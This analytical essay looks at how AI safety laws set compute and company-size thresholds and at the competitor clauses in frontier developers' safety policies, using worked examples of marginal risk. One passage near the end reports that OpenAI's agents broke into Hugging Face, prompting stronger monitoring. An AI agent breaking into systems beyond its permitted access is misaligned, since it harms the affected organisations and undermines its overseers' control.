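In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill written by the AI developer Anthropic. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The threshold for coming under the law was lower, since the draft would treat every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model.

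David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the low cut-off. In a post on X on 17 October, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that established laboratories can absorb the costs of such rules more easily than smaller rivals. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cut-off.

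A higher cut-off would spare more start-ups, but it could also miss capable models. If a leading developer trained a model with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, the model would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, however capable it was. The 10^27 estimate doesn't rule out a capable model below the cut-off, because some developers may need far less compute than others to reach similar results. A model trained with more compute may therefore not be more capable.

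Sacks's point about cost is strong. If a chip from the earlier example costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, one of 10^26 about $140 million and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. A well-funded start-up can already afford a 10^25 run, and more will be able to as chips improve. If the testing, reports and legal advice needed to comply with a law cost $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend 10%. A cut-off that is too low could leave the market to a few large companies, giving customers fewer alternatives if one of them behaved badly.

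However, these costs depend on what a covered company has to do. Registering a model and reporting serious incidents might cost very little, while hiring outside evaluators before every release could ruin a start-up. The same 10^25 cut-off could be reasonable for registration and reporting but too low for mandatory outside evaluation.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks has suggested relying on product liability instead of government approval. Liability has the advantage of needing no size cut-off, since a small company can be sued as easily as a large one. It could work well against a developer whose model caused a traceable accident. But a start-up couldn't pay the damages from a pandemic, and people harmed by fake accounts from ten thousand companies would find it very hard to prove how much of the harm any one company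 had caused.

### Measuring companies, abilities or totals instead

Lawmakers could meet much of Sacks's objection by combining a low compute cut-off with a test of the company's size. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, does this. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill's main limits apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. These limits would not apply to a start-up that spent $14 million on one training run, but they would apply to a large developer even if it kept all its models below 10^26 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

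Research spending is probably a better basis for a threshold than revenue, because a company can develop a dangerous model before it has anything to sell. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot measure proposed to the state's Attorney General, lists several other measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI. To be covered, a company would also need to have systems with certain advanced capabilities, so size alone would not be enough.

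Company-level tests can address some harms that per-model tests miss, such as those from a developer that trains many medium-sized models or runs thousands of copies of a model it never releases. SB 27 would limit the percentage of its compute that a very large developer may use for advanced AI research, including running AI agents, so it would count activities that a measure of training compute alone leaves out. But the limit applies to each company separately, so new companies could still increase the total compute used for this research. Any test based on company size would also exempt small developers, including reckless ones.

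A capability threshold would cover that developer if its model were dangerous. It would also exempt large but harmless models from unnecessary duties, and it wouldn't become outdated just because training got cheaper. AI companies' own safety policies often use capability thresholds for these reasons. But capability thresholds require testing, and if every developer must test its model for dangerous abilities to find out whether it is exempt, the exemption no longer saves small developers much money. Tests can also miss abilities that users later discover, and testing a single model reveals little about what it can do alongside thousands of others.

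The EU's approach is a reasonable compromise. Most developers can rule themselves out by counting the operations used in training, and the Commission can still designate a smaller model whose abilities match those of the leading models. The approach depends on the Commission finding such models in time, since a developer below 10^25 operations has little reason to volunteer that its model is dangerous.

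Another option is to give every developer at least some duties. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations, published by California's government in November 2026, that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A baseline would cover even the least careful developer, but a demanding one could be as burdensome as Sacks fears. The obvious way to limit the burden is to ask little of most developers, such as a named contact and a working way to withdraw a model, and to require testing only for models that might be dangerous. Even so, a Californian shutdown order would not reach a developer abroad that had already published its model.

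None of these measures limits the combined effect of all developers the way a cap on permits limits the waste in a lake. A government could try to cap the total compute used for training, or for running agents, and let companies trade shares of it. That would at least stop the total from growing as new companies joined. But compute used to diagnose cancer would count the same as compute used to run a fake account, so the cap could restrict much useful work without preventing much harm.

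### The numbers that regulators don't have

When harm depends on the total contributed by all developers, exempting some of them is safe only if, as with the lake, the exempt developers' contribution plus what the covered developers still contribute under the law stays below the harm threshold. Scientists can measure waste in tonnes and estimate how much a fishery can survive. For AI, it isn't clear what unit to use, since FLOP measure computation rather than harm. Nor does anyone know how many fake accounts it would take to destroy public trust.

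Regulators also know little about E, which might be large, because exempt developers generally don't have to report what they do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of the year it examined. Google and Meta together owned about a third, but their main AI laboratories had only about 15% of the world's AI compute, because the companies also rent out compute and run systems that recommend videos or posts. These figures don't measure E, since much of the remaining compute is used for harmless work and some of it runs models from the leading developers. But they mean that regulators can't safely assume a law covering the leading laboratories covers most AI activity.

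The size of r is uncertain even for the companies the law covers. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices and then checking what they disclose. Publishing a safety plan might lead a company to reduce its risks considerably or not at all. Data on how much compute these companies use would not resolve the uncertainty, because two companies that use the same amount can take very different precautions.

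For harms that a single model can cause, whether it belongs to the leader or to the least careful developer, the cut-off need only ensure that the most capable exempt model lacks the dangerous ability. A regulator can test this, though it can't infer it from a compute figure. Every few months, it could take the best models below the cut-off, many of which anyone can download, and check whether they can do what the law is meant to prevent. If one can, the cut-off is already too high. There is no comparable test for the combined effect of ten thousand companies on public trust, because each company's system could pass on its own.

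## AI developers and the claim that others will do it anyway

A leading AI developer can't plausibly say that its contribution is too small to matter, because its model alone may be enough for a disaster if it could help terrorists make a biological weapon. But the developer can say that a rival is about to release a similar model, so the danger will exist whether or not it releases its own. It is then like one of the two assassins who shoot the same victim, or one of two plants that each discharge enough waste to destroy the fishery.

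### Competitor clauses in safety policies

The largest developers publish policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks, and several have made their own safeguards depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI published this version, it said it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

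Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company reasoned that these safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It has since revised the framework, most recently in April 2026.

Meta (2025) originally asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected company's network. If so, and if Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. Meta said its approach would manage catastrophic risks without "unduly hindering innovation". The test resembles the but-for test and has the same weakness, because if two models could each enable the attack, neither would count as uniquely enabling it.

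The main test in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier policy in April 2026, is whether a model would "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario. This test is closer than the old one to the material contribution rule in English law, and two models can both meet it. The old test still applies in one part of Meta's highest risk category. Meta has also replaced its promise to stop development at that level with a rule that lets it continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

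Anthropic made the most disputed change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its first policy, from 2023, had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, justifies the change by describing a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if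 competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy also allows arguments about marginal risk, the risk an actor adds to what others would create anyway. Anthropic may argue that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an argument, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

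### The argument in steps

None of these companies claims that a rival's conduct excuses everything. Without the conditions they attach, the argument would run:

1. If this company does not release its model, a rival will release one that is just as dangerous, and just as soon.
2. The chance of a disaster is therefore the same whether or not this company releases.
3. A company needs to hold back only if doing so lowers that chance.
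4. Therefore this company does not need to hold back.

Step 1 is a prediction and step 3 is a moral principle. Parfit's later view would support the conclusion if the company had good reason to be certain of step 1 and had no bad motive. Even then, the argument only concerns what the company should do. If terrorists used both models and either would have been enough, each release could still count as a cause of the disaster under the NESS test.

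### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B have each built a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The terrorists need only one of the models, so the second adds very little to the chance of an attack this year:

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1% | 5% |
| A releases | 5% | 5.1% |

If B releases its model, A's release raises the chance of an attack by only 0.1 percentage points, and the same is true of B's release if A releases too. Together, the two releases raise the chance by 4.1 points. If an attack would kill a million people, the releases cause 41,000 expected deaths, but the two companies' estimates of their marginal risk add up to only 2,000.

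Each company has correctly worked out what its own release changes, assuming the other company's release goes ahead. But adding the two answers together would wrongly suggest that the releases are almost harmless. The Shapley value, which divides the whole increase between the companies, assigns 2.05 points to each.

Each company's excuse also depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose each would hold back only if this lowered the chance of an attack by at least one percentage point. If A expects B to hold back, it expects its own restraint to lower the chance by four points, so it holds back too. If A expects B to release, it expects its restraint to lower the chance by only a tenth of a point, so it releases. The same applies to B. Both companies could therefore end up holding back, or both could release, and in either case each would have predicted the other's choice correctly.

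A also has to be fairly sure what B will do. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will hold back, A's release adds an average of

(0.1 × 4) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.49 points

That is nearly five times what A would report if it treated B's release as certain. A's expected contribution falls below one point only if A is more than about 77% sure that B will release.

### How the baseline rises

When many developers release models in turn, each release becomes part of the background against which the next company measures its own. Suppose that every company may release a model if it adds no more than 0.5 points to the existing yearly chance of a disaster, and that each new model adds 0.4:

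| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Tenth | 4.6% | 5.0% | 0.4 | 4.0 |

All ten releases follow the rule, though together they make a disaster five times as likely. If the companies had to measure from the original level, only the first release would be allowed.

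Developers must also choose whether to count existing AI models in the baseline when they test what a new model can do. Meta includes an outcome in its policy only if people could not bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", which leaves rivals' models out of the comparison. But Meta defines an uplift study as an experiment whose control group may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a step in making a weapon using books and the internet, 25% can with last year's models, and 27% can with the new one. The new model's effect is 22 percentage points on the first comparison and 2 on the second. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the choice of baseline an open question.

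The rising baseline also weakens OpenAI's third condition. If a rival's unsafe release has already raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 5%, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards and raise the chance only to 5.1%, an increase it might not consider meaningful. The fourth condition would still require OpenAI to do better than the rival, but only slightly.

### Whether others would really do it

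The prediction in step 1 is often wrong about timing. If B would release its model six months after A, then A can delay the danger by six months by waiting, which in the example would prevent about 20,000 expected deaths. OpenAI has argued that such delays can be valuable. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help people fix security flaws before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread.

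The company with the most capable model also has the weakest claim that others would do the same, because no rival can match it yet. Releasing the model on the grounds that rivals will soon have one may even help them build it, since they can train their own models on its answers. Anthropic lists this technique, called distillation, as a concern for more capable models.

Developer A can also use this excuse only if rival B's model is just as unsafe, since B's safeguards might otherwise stop the terrorists. Even when both models are unsafe, the second makes the danger harder to remove, because a government would have to withdraw two models instead of one.

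The argument also assumes that rivals' choices are fixed, which the companies' own policies contradict. OpenAI says its safeguards may change if a rival releases a dangerous system. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards in some circumstances. So each company should expect its own conduct to affect at least some of the others.

One company's example can influence governments too. Anthropic says it hoped others would draw on its first policy, and GovAI reports that such company frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is some evidence that voluntary restraint can have effects beyond the company, although lawmakers might have passed similar laws without the frameworks.

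Abandoning restraint can also influence other developers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. If rivals draw the same conclusion, they will have less reason to keep their own commitments.

AI companies may be poor judges of whether holding back is pointless, because they profit from concluding that it is. In the German experiment, the excuse that someone else would do it anyway also swayed people even when it was irrelevant to the real stakes.

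### When pausing alone makes things worse

Anthropic defends its decision by citing the worry that rivals may be more dangerous than a careful company, not just equally dangerous. In that case, the careful company would increase the risk by stopping. In Parfit's terms, it would be on a lower peak, where changing course alone makes things worse.

Suppose two companies are racing to build a very powerful system. The careful one has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets there first, and the careless one has a 10% chance. If both continue, the careful company has a 60% chance of winning. If it pauses, its chance falls to 20%. The risk of catastrophe is then

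- (0.6 × 2%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 5.2% if it continues
- (0.2 × 2%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 8.4% if it pauses

On these figures, the company should stay in the race. But competition may also make both companies less careful. If the race doubles the risk each would take, continuing carries a 10.4% risk, and pausing is better. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much a careful company's presence speeds up everyone else. Nobody has reliable figures for that, and any company can claim to be the careful one.

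This defence also justifies less than the competitor clauses allow. It gives a company a reason to keep up with its rivals, but not to drop safeguards that hardly slow it down, such as refusing to help design weapons. It is a better defence of Anthropic's decision than of OpenAI's clause.

Companies adopt some safeguards even though they impose a serious burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described stronger monitoring and security after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its Astra model might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. This shows that competition leaves a company some room to act alone, though not that OpenAI would have accepted a long pause.

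Anthropic warns in its policy that AI able to automate AI research could make other threats develop very quickly, yet it competes to build ever more capable models. Critics can reasonably object to this, because Anthropic calls other developers' risks unavoidable and a rival could say the same about Anthropic's. Anthropic can reply that it openly describes the problem and asks for rules that would bind it too. This is a good defense against a charge of hypocrisy but a weaker one against a charge of danger, because a company can sincerely want a common limit and still add to the risk while it waits for one.

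### Conditional commitments

Anthropic replaced its unilateral commitments with three that depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
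- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic doesn't promise in any of these to delay when it is level with a careless competitor, the case that originally worried it. The second also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of having adequate safeguards, the chance that all five do is 33%. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

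Conditional commitments work better when rivals make matching ones and outsiders can check them. If A and B each promised to hold back as long as the other did, both would hold back and the chance of an attack would stay at 1%. But if each waited for proof that the other was holding back, they might never start. A group of five developers could agree that the commitment takes effect once four have signed. The four would then still be bound if the fifth refused, although the one that refused could still cause the disaster.

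### Baselines that leave out rivals' models

Another remedy is to measure each model against a world without its rivals' models. A and B would then each report an increase of 4 points, and neither could leave the danger out of its report by pointing to the other. Anthropic's policy already suggests a similar comparison for one of its biological weapons thresholds, using a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The policy also commits Anthropic to assessing absolute risk, and to acknowledging when this is significant even if Anthropic's marginal contribution is small.

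A fixed baseline doesn't show that holding back would help. It also becomes less realistic with time, because it counts help that people could already get from an older model as part of a new model's effect. A company might then spend heavily on safeguards that prevent nothing. It is probably best to publish both the fixed and the marginal figures. A government needs the fixed one to see how much danger the industry has created, and a company needs the marginal one to see what it could change alone.

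### Common rules

If the law required the same safeguards from companies A and B, neither would have to guess what the other will do, and neither would lose its position by complying. Safeguards that removed nine-tenths of the added risk would lower the chance of an attack from 5.1% to about 1.4%.

Anthropic says third parties should decide whether each leading developer's argument for safety is adequate, and countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. In October, OpenAI called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change incentives and help monitor compliance. It said it would publish detailed proposals soon. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down without help from regulators.

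Such rules would have to reach every developer able to cause the harm. If a third developer had an equally dangerous model but fell below the statutory threshold or worked abroad, A and B could again argue that their safeguards made almost no difference.
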